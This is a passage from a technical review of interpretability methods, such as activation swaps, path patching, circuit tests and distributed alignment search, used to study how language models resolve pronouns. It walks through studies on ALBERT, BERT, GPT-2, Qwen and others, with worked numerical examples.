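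*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) illustrates what can go wrong without such controls. It studied prompts that asked language models to add or subtract clock times, among other tasks. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, one attention head seemed likely to hold the instruction to add. The model did worse when Quirke removed a group of five heads that included it, and restoring this head's original activations on the same prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

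Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21. A control swap between prompts that asked for the same computation produced a rise of 1.34. The activation carried over a good deal of general context, so the rise of 1.21 doesn't show that the activation contained a specific instruction to add.

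Quirke ran the full set of controls on about eight combinations of model and task, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and found no clean transfer of a computation in any combination. This doesn't rule out a transferable instruction in components Quirke didn't test. For pronouns, the result means that a shift towards George after a swap is much stronger evidence if a control swap of similar size that keeps the referent the same doesn't change the odds. Quirke also counted a transfer as successful only if the preferred answer changed, which excludes small shifts in probability.

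### Swapping parts of an attention head

Swapping a whole activation shows where the relevant information is, but not how it got there. To find out, Yamakoshi and colleagues swapped four vectors inside each attention head separately:

| Vector | What an effect indicates |
|---|---|
| Output at a token | The head adds relevant information to that token |
| Query at a token | The cue affects which other tokens the head copies from |
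| Key at a token | The cue affects how much the head copies from that token |
| Value at a token | The cue affects what the head copies from that token |

Suppose a head copies information from "available" to "George". Swapping its value vector at "available" should then change the prediction, and so should swapping its output at "George". When Yamakoshi and colleagues found matching effects, they described the head as a link from the cue to the candidates. This inference is loose because several tokens can receive the same value vector, and the effect of swapping it may depend on a token other than "George". Path patching tests such links more directly by changing what one component passes to another.

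Head 8 behaved differently in the two conditions. In an example sentence with only a context cue, swapping its output strongly affected the choice of name, both at the comma around layer 8 and at the blank a few layers later. Swapping its value vector at "successful" accounted for much of the total effect in the middle layers. In the syntax-only version, the head seemed mainly to move information from the verb to the blank.

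After a correction for the number of tests, 23 of the 64 heads significantly affected the prediction in at least one layer and at one kind of token. With a stricter threshold of p < 0.001, 11 remained. These counts depend on ALBERT sharing its parameters across layers. In most models, the heads in different layers are separate components, so researchers would have to count each one.

From the heads with significant effects, Yamakoshi and colleagues assembled a rough route:

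1. Heads 8 and 11 copy information from the cue to neutral words elsewhere in the sentence.
2. Heads 45 and 53 add information to the two candidates.
3. In the last layer, head 60 copies from one of the candidates to the blank.

The evidence for the last step comes from the keys at the names. Suppose the blank's query gives "Paul" a score of 2 and "George" a score of 1, and ignore all other tokens. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the head copies mostly from "Paul". If swapping the keys reverses the scores, the head copies mostly from "George". The cue can therefore change which name the head copies from without changing what it would copy from either name.

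The route is an average over many sentences, so any one sentence may follow only part of it. The reported layers fit this order only loosely. For the first step, Yamakoshi and colleagues cite one effect at head 8 in layer 10, but their example for head 45 in the second step is in layer 8. Head 11 fits better, with an effect at the cue in layer 6.

Swapping the outputs of the attention heads together, in every layer up to a given point, largely reproduced the effects of swapping whole activations at the candidates, the blank and other words. The heads as a group therefore carry most of the information that reaches those positions, though what each head contributes remains uncertain.

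Many heads had effects in one condition but not the other. Those specific to the context cue tended to be in earlier layers and act at words other than the blank, while those specific to grammar tended to act at the blank. Yamakoshi and colleagues call this pattern highly exploratory, and their method of classifying heads may make it look sharper than it is. They counted an effect only if it passed a threshold of p < 0.005, so a head that barely passed in one condition and barely missed in the other would count as specific. A direct test of the difference between the two conditions would be more convincing.

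### Backup heads and joint effects

Changing one component at a time can mislead when several components contribute to the same result. Yamakoshi and colleagues note that this method misses heads that can replace each other and counts heads separately when they only work together.

Suppose heads X and Y both bring information about "successful" to the name "Paul", and replacing all of that information would give an odds ratio of 7.5. The results of the swaps depend on how the heads combine:

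| Swap | Either head is enough | Both heads are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| X only | 1 | 7.5 |
| Y only | 1 | 7.5 |
| X and Y | 7.5 | 7.5 |

If either of two heads is enough to produce an effect, both look irrelevant when researchers test them separately. If both are necessary, each seems responsible for the whole effect, so adding their contributions counts it twice. The list of 23 heads in ALBERT could therefore include some that make no separate contribution and omit others that matter.

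*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) distinguishes two ways one component can hide another. In overdetermination, both are active and either would be sufficient by itself. In preemption, a backup head affects the output only when the main head does not. Backup heads are easier to find because researchers can disable the main head and check whether a new one starts to matter. With overdetermination, no single change indicates where to look, so researchers may have to search over groups of components.

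The number of groups grows quickly with their size. A model with 12 layers of 64 heads has 768 combinations of head and layer, which form 294,528 pairs and far more groups of three or four. Even testing single components takes many runs. Swapping four vectors for every head, layer and token in a 15-token sentence takes 46,080 runs in each direction. Yamakoshi and colleagues needed 200 hours on two graphics processors for their whole analysis.

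Larger models need a shortcut, and a common one is attribution patching. Let M be the log odds for Paul, a the original activation and δ the difference between it and the replacement. A swap measures the actual change,

M(a + δ) − M(a)

whereas attribution patching estimates it from the slope of M at a:

∇M · δ

Researchers can calculate these slopes for every component in a single backward pass, the procedure normally used to adjust parameters during training. The estimate is exact only if M changes in a straight line between the two activations. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from how later parts of the network respond to the change. They developed a score that identifies unreliable estimates and a correction that also accounts for the curvature of M. The correction reduced the error by up to 82% on the 8-billion-parameter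 Llama 3.1.

A better estimate for single components doesn't solve the problem of joint effects. When researchers swap two components together, the result includes an interaction:

joint effect = effect of X + effect of Y + interaction

On the logarithmic scale, the joint effect in the example is 2.01 in both cases. If either head is enough, the separate effects are both 0 and the interaction is 2.01. If both heads are necessary, the separate effects add up to 4.02 and the interaction is −2.01. Zhang and Wang note that the number of calculations needed to measure the interactions for all pairs grows with the square of the number of components.

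Swapping whole activations has the same weakness. Yamakoshi and colleagues replaced the activation at one token at a time, so when they changed the one at "Paul", the one at "George" still came from the original sentence. Swapping both names together might have had a larger effect, or an effect in an earlier layer.

### Lexical preferences

Even a swap that works perfectly can reveal a mechanism that has little to do with the situation the sentences describe. If ALBERT relied on word associations, such as the one between "pie" and "tasty", researchers would still find a real route from the cue to the candidates, but that route would carry those associations. Yamakoshi and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of their result.

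Their word-vector check solved only 9 or 10 of the 63 pairs that ALBERT got right, so simple associations between two words are unlikely to explain most of the effects. Associations with longer phrases might still explain them.

Researchers could test this more directly by hiding "tried to call" in both sentences and exchanging the activations of "successful" and "available" again. If the odds shifted as much as before, ALBERT would be relying on an association between the cue and the names or their positions. A much smaller shift would suggest that the cue's effect depends on what the sentence says about the call. The effects at "tried to call" in the example sentence fit the second possibility, but they come from only one sentence.

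### A daughter and a tutor

The sentences that Leon Villagra and colleagues used, such as "Mary asked her daughter Sally if she understood the assignment", suit studies of next-word models better than many Winograd pairs do, because the cue (here, "daughter") comes before the pronoun. If "tutor" replaces "daughter", readers prefer Mary to Sally as the referent of "she", because someone who asks a tutor this is asking about their own understanding.

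Simovic and Chambers (2026), in *Perspective Reasoning as a Determinant of Entities' Prominence in Discourse*, measured how strongly people respond to this change. They showed 60 participants sentences such as "Max asked his son Gerald if he understood the assignment correctly". Participants chose Max, the subject, as the referent of "he" only 12.5% of the time. Changing one word to make Gerald the tutor raised this to 85.8%.

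The pair also distinguishes between two shortcuts a model might use. A model that always prefers the subject gets only the tutor sentence right. A model could also learn from ordinary text that a pronoun after "asked" usually refers to the person being asked, as it did in 88% of the "asked" examples that Simovic and Chambers examined in a large collection of fiction. Such a model would get only the son sentence right. To get both right, a model should have to take account of Gerald's role.

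Other sentences in the same study are less suitable for swaps at the pronoun. In "Stella asked Emily if she could have another slice of cake", 91% of choices were for Stella, but the words about cake, which show that the question is a request for permission, come after "she". A next-word model therefore can't use them at the pronoun.

Leon Villagra and colleagues looked for layers whose activations affect how the model interprets these sentences, then perturbed those activations to test the causal link. They also compared models at different stages of training to see when a preference for subjects appears and when more flexible interpretation develops. Their results exist only as a conference abstract, which gives no model names, layers or effect sizes. It also doesn't specify whether the perturbation was a swap between matched sentences, an erasure or some other edit. The abstract therefore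 doesn't establish whether next-word models use a route like ALBERT's.

In an interchange intervention on this pair, researchers could copy the activation at "she" from the tutor sentence into the daughter sentence, then add a question about who might not have understood the assignment and compare the probabilities of "Mary" and "Sally". They would also need to swap the activations at other tokens. The question comes after both "daughter" and "she", so attention heads could copy information directly from "daughter" and the model could work out the referent again.

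### Swaps in next-word models

No published study appears to have repeated the full set of Winograd swaps on a recent next-word model. The existing work on such models uses different pronoun tasks. Yamakoshi and colleagues could test only GPT-4's answers because OpenAI doesn't give outside researchers access to GPT-4's activations. Models with downloadable parameters have since improved a great deal, so repeating the swaps on a recent model is now possible.

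The closest comparison of masked and next-word models is by Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* They used short biographies that mention the same person several times. One is about Ron Masak, "an American actor", followed by "He" and then a gap for "his". For the matched text, they changed the name to Amy Willinsky, "actor" to "actress" and "He" to "She". They then copied the value vector of one token at a time from the changed text into the original. Replacing only the value vector leaves the attention weights in that layer as they were, so the swap changes what the heads copy but not where they copy it from. The score was the fall in the probability of the right pronoun:

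score = P(his) before − P(his) after

They trained BERT and GPT-2 further on the pronoun task, then tested both on 1,435 biographies containing two to six gender cues each. In BERT, swapping the first cue usually reduced the probability most. In GPT-2, later cues mattered more, except in biographies with only two cues. Those cues were the person's first and last names, and last names rarely indicate gender.

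A second method, which set value vectors to zero and measured how much the target word's activation changed, gave the same contrast. BERT still depended most on the first cue when the researchers replaced the names with "he" or "she", so the pattern wasn't specific to first names. Raw attention weights showed no clear pattern.

The two models thus relied on opposite ends of the same texts, which is a reason not to assume that ALBERT's route exists in next-word models. However, the task was easier than choosing between Paul and George, because each biography is about one person and a model can produce the right pronoun from gender alone.

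Dang and colleagues swapped activations in a next-word model that had to choose between singular and plural pronouns. They found considerable effects only at the words they had changed and at the last token, where the model predicts the pronoun. This pattern looks more like ALBERT's direct route for grammar than its longer route for context cues, perhaps because the choice between "her" and "them" depends largely on number. Trinley and colleagues also studied which pronoun a model produces for a person it has already read about, so their interventions don't show how a model chooses between two people who share a pronoun.

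## Finding the attention heads that carry referent information

Yamakoshi and colleagues used swaps to find the attention heads in ALBERT that carry information about the referent. A simpler first step is to look for heads that, at the pronoun, put most of their attention weight on the antecedent. This pattern alone doesn't show that the model uses a head to carry referent information, because the head may copy something else, and later layers may not use what it copies.

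### A coreference head in BERT

*What Does BERT Look At?* treated each of BERT's 144 heads as a ready-made coreference system. For each mention of an entity, the head's answer was the word with the highest weight. The best was head 4 in layer 5, shown here with the rules it competed against:

| Method | All mentions | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest earlier mention | 27% | 29% |
| Nearest mention with the same main word | 52% | 47% |
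| Rule using wording, number, gender and person | 69% | 70% |
| Head 4 in layer 5 | 65% | 64% |

The head is 6 points less accurate on pronouns than the fullest rule, so its accuracy is no reason to think it tracks more than gender, number and recency. The researchers also never removed the head or changed its output, so their result doesn't show that BERT uses the head to interpret pronouns.

The same study found that in layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention goes to a special token that separates two passages of text. The gradients of BERT's training loss suggested that changing these attention weights would barely affect its predictions, so a large weight may have little influence. The researchers suspect that a head attends to the separator when the pattern it specialises in is absent. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review, cites evidence that BERT's attention weights are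 a weak guide to the antecedents of reflexive pronouns such as "herself".

### Path patching

Swapping a head's output between two matched texts shows whether the head affects the model's prediction, but not how. Head X might add information directly to the residual stream from which the model computes its prediction, or a later head, Y, might use X's output to determine which word to copy from. An ordinary swap changes the prediction through both routes at once.

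Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate them. Their task has no pronouns. GPT-2 small, a next-word model with 12 layers, reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The matched text has three unrelated names in place of Mary, John and John, so nothing in it indicates who gets the drink. To measure the effect of X on Y alone:

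1. Run the model on both texts and save the activations.
2. Run the original text again with X's output from the matched text, but hold every other head's output at its original value. The feedforward networks respond as usual.
3. Save the query, key or value that Y would compute in this run.
4. Run the original text one last time, changing only that query, key or value at Y, and measure the prediction.

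Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 prevents X from affecting Y through a third head. To measure X's direct effect on the output, researchers use the final residual stream in place of Y.

Suppose the log odds for "Mary" over "John" are 3. An ordinary swap of X's output lowers them to 1, while path patching from X to the model's output lowers them only to 2.5. Most of X's effect therefore goes through later heads, and the researchers can test each of those heads as Y.

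Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first found three heads that copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. They then used path patching into the queries of those heads to find four earlier heads that reduce the copying heads' attention to "John". The finished circuit, meaning a set of components that together produce a behaviour, had 26 heads in seven groups.

### "Mary and her sister" and "Mary and her bike"

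Dang and colleagues used both kinds of swap to study how a model chooses between "her" and "them". They wrote 300 openings like "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at" and 300 that replace the sister with an object such as a bike. People rarely wave at bikes, so "her" should follow the openings with objects. All the openings have the same number of tokens, and the genders of the people vary at random. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and GPT-2 medium. For the swaps, they kept only the sister openings after which the model predicted a plural pronoun.

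They first measured the models' preferences on a separate set of 349 openings. Their statistical model gives these estimates of the probability of the plural pronoun minus that of the singular one, for people of different genders:

| Phrase | "and" | "with" |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and/with David | 0.33 | −0.34 |
| Mary and/with her brother | 0.13 | −0.46 |
| Mary and/with her bike | −0.53 | −0.63 |

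Earlier experiments found the same tendencies in people, who are more likely to use "they" for two entities that are similar or joined by "and". Dang and colleagues did not run their own tests on people, so they can compare only the direction of the preferences, not their strength.

They then copied activations from the bike sentences into the sister sentences and calculated the percentage change in the probability of the plural pronoun. A fall from 0.40 to 0.30, for instance, counts as −25%. In the larger Qwen model, which has 28 layers, they describe three groups of heads:

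| Group | Evidence from interventions | Evidence from attention patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun selection (layer 23, heads 12 and 13) | Swaps here lower the plural pronoun most, and layer 23 is the only layer whose attention heads affect the output directly | "At" attends to "Mary" and "sister", but mainly to "Mary" in bike sentences |
| Plurality formation (chiefly layer 17, head 9) | Swaps here affect the value vector that the selection heads read at "sister" | "At" attends to all of "Mary and her sister", but only as far as "her" in bike sentences |
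| Pronoun interpretation (layer 13, head 6) | It accounts for about 25% of the probability difference | "He" attends to "John" and "her" to "Mary"; "them", if added, attends to the whole phrase |

The interventions give stronger evidence for the selection heads than for the others. Swapping their keys or values at "sister" sharply lowered the probability of the plural pronoun, while swapping their queries at "at" had no effect. The information that decides the pronoun is therefore at the second noun, much as it stayed at the two names in ALBERT. The model also favoured the plural more when "at" gave more attention to the second noun relative to the first (correlations of 0.78 and 0.77). But these correlations pool the two sets of sentences, so they may partly reflect the difference between the sister sentences and the bike sentences.

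The name "plurality formation" is based mostly on attention patterns. Path patching shows that these heads help determine what the selection heads read at "sister". That information might be "part of a group with Mary" or just "a person", since replacing the sister with a bike changes both. Dang and colleagues also changed "and" to "with" in some sentences, which keeps the sister, but the path they report between the two groups of heads comes from the bike sentences.

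This step has another gap. They emphasise the attention pattern at "at", the last word, but nothing a head adds there can reach "sister", because a next-word model only passes information from earlier words to later ones. Layer 17's behaviour at "sister" would be better evidence.

The interpretation head looks most like a record of which person each pronoun refers to. Dang and colleagues suggest that it maps coreference but may have no direct part in choosing the pronoun. In their example sentence, "he" can only refer to John and "her" only to Mary, so a head that matched pronouns to names by gender would show the same pattern.

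The task limits what we can learn about referents from the circuit. An output of "them" rather than "her" shows that the model treats two people as possible recipients of the wave. When the model outputs "her" after "Mary and her sister", we can't tell which woman the pronoun refers to. Dang and colleagues didn't isolate a complete circuit. They found that a late feedforward network strongly affects the plural pronoun, but they didn't establish what that network does.

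### Earlier circuits for "he" and "she"

Before path patching, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied a method from medical statistics to language models. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches for which patients take aspirin, and the aspirin then affects the disease. In a language model, a changed word corresponds to the drug and an attention head to the aspirin. The "indirect effect" is the change in the output when the head changes as if the word had changed, while the word stays the same. The "direct effect" is the change in the output when the word changes and the head stays fixed. In path patching, a head's direct effect is instead the effect it has on the output without passing through later heads.

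One of their test sentences begins "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The model is likely to continue with "was caring" if it takes "she" to be the nurse, and with "was screaming" if it takes her to be the farmer. The researchers changed "she" to "he" and measured how much the ratio of the two continuations' probabilities changed. They then kept "she" in the text but gave each head the attention weights it would have had with "he".

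In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing them all, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. In one example, a head in layer 5 attended from "she" to the nurse and one in layer 4 attended to the farmer. Unlike the work on BERT's head, this experiment shows that the attention weights affect the output. But the effect was small. Replacing "she" with "he" raised the ratio by 25% on average in the 87 sentences the researchers selected for having a clear effect, and by about 12% in all 160. Results for BERT and other masked models depended on how the researchers scored the continuations.

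These heads seem to help choose a person based on a stereotype, since nothing in the text up to "she" indicates which of the two is a woman. If a nurse examined another nurse, the stereotype would apply equally to both, and the same mechanism could not use it to tell them apart.

Mathwin and colleagues (2023) studied a simpler prompt, "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which GPT-2 small should continue with "he". *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes their preliminary circuit. They found it with a program that removes connections one at a time and restores only those whose loss noticeably changes the output. In the matched prompts, "That person" replaces the name. The circuit has three main steps:

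1. The first layer processes the name "Dave".
2. At "is", heads in layers 4 and 6 copy information from the name.
3. At the end of the prompt, heads in layers 9 and 10 copy from "is" and produce "he".

The heads that finally produce the pronoun attend to "is", not to "Dave". A search for heads that attend from the pronoun's position to its antecedent would have missed them, so relying on attention patterns can mean missing a relevant head as well as picking an irrelevant one.

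### Tracking gender without tracking a person

Dave is the only person in that prompt, so the model may copy only the information "male" to "is". It could then produce "he" without representing whom the pronoun refers to.

Newer work suggests that a good part of the circuit for choosing a pronoun deals with the gender a word conveys, wherever that gender comes from. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, isolated a circuit for each of several tasks in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Some prompts call for a pronoun ("The sister is nice, isn't") and others for a statement of gender ("The sister identifies as"). In the Llama model, the circuits for stating gender recovered on average about 73% of the model's performance on supplying a pronoun, and only slightly more, 77%, on other prompts about stating gender. A circuit found with stereotypes, such as that a nurse is female, also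 fully recovered the model's performance on prompts where the word "she" gives the gender.

When the referent is a person, a fairer test would include a second person. In "So Dave, who met Sarah, is a really great friend, isn't", the answer is "he", and swapping the names changes it to "she". A circuit that passed along the gender of the most recent name would fail. Success would show that the model had selected the right person's gender, though it could do this by finding the grammatical subject. If both people are men, the test needs a different output, such as a name. Trinley and colleagues' work on pronoun fidelity, which separates two ways of copying a pronoun, starts from texts with two people for a similar reason.

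### Testing a proposed circuit

The first question is whether the circuit is enough by itself. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside their circuit with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The log odds for the right name fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Mathwin and colleagues' circuit kept about 65%. Dang and colleagues report no figure because they didn't extract a whole circuit.

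A circuit's score depends heavily on what replaces the activations in the rest of the model. *CircuitKIT* (2026) tested twelve circuits that all scored at least 0.91 out of 1 when the replacements were activations from a matched text, but scored between 0.24 and 1.00 when the replacements were zeros. It also found two circuits that performed equally well on Wang and colleagues' task, although one contained none of the heads that the original study had identified. A high score therefore shows that a circuit can do the task, but other circuits may do it too.

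The behaviour can survive damage to the circuit. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three heads that copy "Mary", the log odds fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They guessed that this came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) ruled that out as a general explanation by finding similar compensation in a model trained without dropout. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some of the apparent repair comes from heads that push against the main heads even in the intact model and push less when the main heads are gone, so that part isn't a reaction to damage.

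*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a search for such backups that also tests whether they really carry out the repair. Wang and colleagues checked for missing heads in another way. They removed the same heads, K, from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compared the remaining log odds F:

gap = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If the circuit includes everything relevant, the gap should be small for every choice of K. It was small for random choices of K and when K was a single group of heads. But a search for the worst case found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's original log odds, so the circuit was still missing something.

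*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compared circuits for one task across differently worded templates and found little overlap. It concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because the task can be worded in endless ways. An average over many templates can therefore describe a circuit that the model doesn't use for any of them.

A good circuit should also predict the model's errors. Wang and colleagues' circuit detects the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name, "Mary had a good day." GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence that repeated "John" instead caused almost no errors, so merely adding a sentence was not the cause.

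Dang and colleagues found similar heads in the smaller Qwen model and GPT-2 medium. They also tried one alternative wording, "Yesterday, John saw Mary and her sister and waved at", and report that the attention patterns stayed the same. They didn't test sentences in which the two people appear in separate phrases, such as "John met Mary at the shop. They bought some milk," where the model can't rely on "and" to find the pair.

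## Searching for a subspace that controls the pronoun

Swapping a whole activation also replaces much information unrelated to the referent, and changing an activation along a probe's direction may have little effect on the output. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which instead looks for directions along which swapping activations between two sentences changes the model's answer as a hypothesis predicts.

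### Writing the hypothesis as a small causal model

The hypothesis takes the form of a small causal model, which is a few variables with rules for computing each one from the others. For sentences about phone calls, it might have a single intermediate variable, the referent's role:

1. The verb and the cue determine the role, which is either "caller" or "person called".
2. The role and the two names determine the answer.

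Researchers copy part of the network's activation from one sentence, called the source, into its activation for another, called the base. Suppose the base is "Joe tried to ring Mike but he wasn't available" and the source is "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful". The small model outputs "Mike" for the base. Setting the role to "caller", its value in the source, changes the output to "Joe". A network that works this way should also output "Joe" after researchers replace the right part of its activation for the base with the same part from the source. If that part carried over a name instead of a role, the output would be "Paul".

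Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the small model predicts.

### Rotating an activation before the swap

The simplest way to swap part of an activation is to exchange some of its numbers. This fails if the network spreads a variable over many of them. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It turns the inputs into an activation of two numbers and answers "true" if their sum is above 1.8.

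| | Activation | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, with inputs 1 and 1 | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | true |
| Base, with inputs 0 and 1 | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | false |
| Base with the source's first number | (0.60, 0.94) | 1.54 | false |
| Base with the source's first number after rotation | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | true |

According to the hypothesis, the network keeps the two inputs separate, so copying the first input from the source should change the answer to "true". Copying the first activation doesn't do this, because the network's weights have rotated the inputs by 20 degrees and each activation mixes both inputs. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees gives (1, 1) for the source and (0, 1) for the base. Copying the first number from the source to the base then gives (1, 1), and rotating this into the network's original coordinates gives the last row of the table.

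In a language model nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so the search has to learn it. It starts from a random rotation, performs many swaps, compares the model's answers with the predicted ones, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the difference. The language model and the hypothesis stay fixed. In the simplest case, the search learns a single direction a, of length one, and the swap is

new activation = b + (a·s − a·b)a

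where b is the base's activation and s the source's. This moves b to the source's position along a and leaves the rest alone.

Geiger and colleagues first tried the method on a small network that judged whether two pairs of objects either both matched or both didn't. The hypothesis that the network first computes whether each pair matches scored 100%, but only 60% when the search did not use rotation. A rival hypothesis, that the network stores the identity of the first object, scored about 50%, which is chance.

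Their second experiment shows that a subspace can score perfectly for a variable it doesn't store. BERT had to judge whether one sentence followed from another when they differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The search found a subspace that scored 100% for a variable recording whether the first word implied the second. But a further rotation could split this subspace into one part for each word, with an accuracy of up to 98%. The subspace held the two words, from which BERT could still work out the relation later.

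The same could happen with "Sally frightened Mary because she was so terrifying" if the full stop's activation represents the verb and the adjective separately. Swapping both would transfer everything needed to identify "she", so the model's answer would change as predicted even though the activation did not yet represent who "she" was. Researchers should therefore also check whether a successful subspace splits into parts that each represent a single word.

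### Learning how many dimensions to swap

In the original method, researchers choose the number of dimensions and repeat the search for each number they want to try. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a "boundless" version that learns the number too. Each rotated dimension gets a weight between 0 (keep the base's value) and 1 (take the source's). For dimension i, with learned boundaries c₁ and c₂, the weight is

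σ((i − c₁)/β) × σ((c₂ − i)/β)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how gradual the boundaries are. Suppose the boundaries are at 0 and 100. With β at 50, dimensions 90 and 110 have weights of 0.47 and 0.41, so the swap blends the two activations in both dimensions. With β at 0.1, the weights are 1 and 0. Training lowers β gradually, so the boundaries can move smoothly before they become sharp.

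### A technician, a customer and three hypotheses

Trinley and colleagues used the boundless version to study how models choose a pronoun in the RUFF texts. Their main example is the text about a technician ("they") and a customer ("she"). They tested three hypotheses about how a model chooses the technician's next pronoun: binding, in which it retrieves the pronoun the text linked to the technician ("they"); recency ("she"); and stereotype ("he").

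They tested ten models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and ran the full search on the six smallest. The customer's sentence lowered accuracy from 83% to 51% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 94% to 80% in Gemma 2 9B.

To find each model's stereotypes, they gave it the last sentence without any context. The smallest OLMo model preferred "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurse, while the 7-billion-parameter one preferred "she" for nearly all of them, including firefighter. These two models' preferences are closer to a default pronoun, used regardless of occupation, than to a stereotype.

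The researchers built three diagnostic sets of 14,400 items each. In each set, two hypotheses agree about the source so that the third stands apart:

| Set meant to isolate | Pronouns in the base | Pronoun in the source | Predictions listed for the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | technician "they", customer "she" | technician "she" | binding and recency "she" |
| Recency | technician "they", customer "she" | technician "he" | binding and stereotype "he", recency "she" |
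| Binding | technician "they", customer "he" | technician "she" | recency and stereotype "he", binding "she" |

The sources in these published examples don't mention the customer, so their last pronoun is always the technician's. The recency predictions in the second and third rows therefore only make sense if they come from the customer in the base, which means recency predicts the same pronoun before and after the swap. The stereotype doesn't change either, because both texts are about a technician. If the other items follow this pattern, a swap that did nothing could count as a success whenever the model had already followed recency or the stereotype. To rule this out, we would need the same scores without any swap, which the paper doesn't give.

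### Scores and layers

The researchers first trained a search at a range of layers and kept the layer with the highest score for each hypothesis:

| Model | Binding | Stereotype | Recency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 78% | 74% | 78% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 78% | 60% | 78% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 94% | 67% | 64% |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 62% | 76% | 72% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 100% | 90% | 100% |
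| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 74% | 84% | 76% |

Random guessing among the three pronouns would score about 33%. Trinley and colleagues conclude that all three mechanisms exist somewhere in every model and that none dominates throughout. They chose the layers using the same evaluation items that produced these scores, so the scores are somewhat inflated. The hypotheses can also predict the same answer to an item by coincidence, so the team searched again, training on the diagnostic sets. The subspace for the hypothesis that a set was meant to isolate scored highest in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and set, compared with about six expected by chance.

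The paper also argues that the mechanisms are at different depths, but its layer numbers conflict. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the text puts binding at layer 8, recency at layer 6 and stereotype at layer 0. The table of best layers gives 14, 16 and 14 respectively. The table for the transfer test differs from both, with recency at layer 0 and stereotype at layer 6. The two tables differ for four of the six models. If the table of best layers is right, the mechanisms in this OLMo model are at most two layers apart, which is poor evidence for separate depths.

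### Applying one subspace to another's items

A subspace for recency should work on items that test recency and fail on the others. To check this, the researchers froze each learned rotation and scored it on all three diagnostic sets. These are the results for two of the models:

| Model and subspace | Recency set | Binding set | Stereotype set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, binding | 26% | 51% | 44% |
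| Gemma, stereotype | 14% | 70% | 70% |
| Gemma, recency | 99% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen, binding | 32% | 34% | 94% |
| Qwen, stereotype | 39% | 37% | 81% |
| Qwen, recency | 90% | 78% | 53% |

In all six models, the recency subspace scored highest on the recency set. The binding and stereotype subspaces tended to do well or badly on the same sets, so Trinley and colleagues describe them as one overlapping subspace and recency as a distinct one.

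The evidence for recency is fairly good, subject to the doubt about swaps that change nothing, but the evidence for binding is much weaker. On the set meant to isolate binding, the binding subspace did not score highest in any of the six models. The recency subspace scored highest in four and the stereotype subspace in two. The search may therefore have found directions that link an occupation to some pronoun, without separating information in the text about this technician from the model's stereotype of technicians in general.

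### A mixture of the three

To see how the hypotheses combine, the researchers fitted a simple formula to the models' probabilities for "he", "she" and "they". Each pronoun gets a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

score of a pronoun = w_B (if binding predicts it) + w_R (if recency predicts it) + w_S (if the stereotype predicts it)

In the technician example, suppose the weights are 1 for binding, 2 for recency and 0.5 for the stereotype. The scores are then 1 for "they", 2 for "she" and 0.5 for "he", and the probabilities are 23%, 63% and 14%.

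The paper reports that this mixture explains 91% to 99.5% of the models' predictions. These figures are similarities between two sets of probabilities (one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence), not shares of correct predictions, and this measure is high even for mediocre fits. If a model gives "she" 45%, "he" 35% and "they" 20%, and the mixture swaps the probabilities of "she" and "he", the similarity is about 99% even though the model favours "she" and the mixture favours "he".

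Simpler formulas also scored well. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the full mixture reached 97.0% and recency alone 96.6%. A good fit shows that the three predictions are enough to approximate the probabilities, but not that the model contains three mechanisms. It also doesn't confirm the learned subspaces, because the probabilities came from runs in which the researchers swapped the whole residual stream at one layer, without any rotation.

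Removing binding from the mixture barely changed the similarity, and in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model raised it from 95.3% to 97.5%. Trinley and colleagues conclude that binding contributes little and can even add noise. But the comparison is uneven, because recency and stereotype each have a separate weight for every pronoun, while binding has a single weight. The separate weights mean that recency and stereotype can also fit a general preference for "he", and that removing them both takes away six of the seven weights. The full mixture can also reproduce any smaller one by setting the extra weights to zero, so when a smaller one scores higher, the cause may be the fitting procedure.

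### Two ways of copying a pronoun

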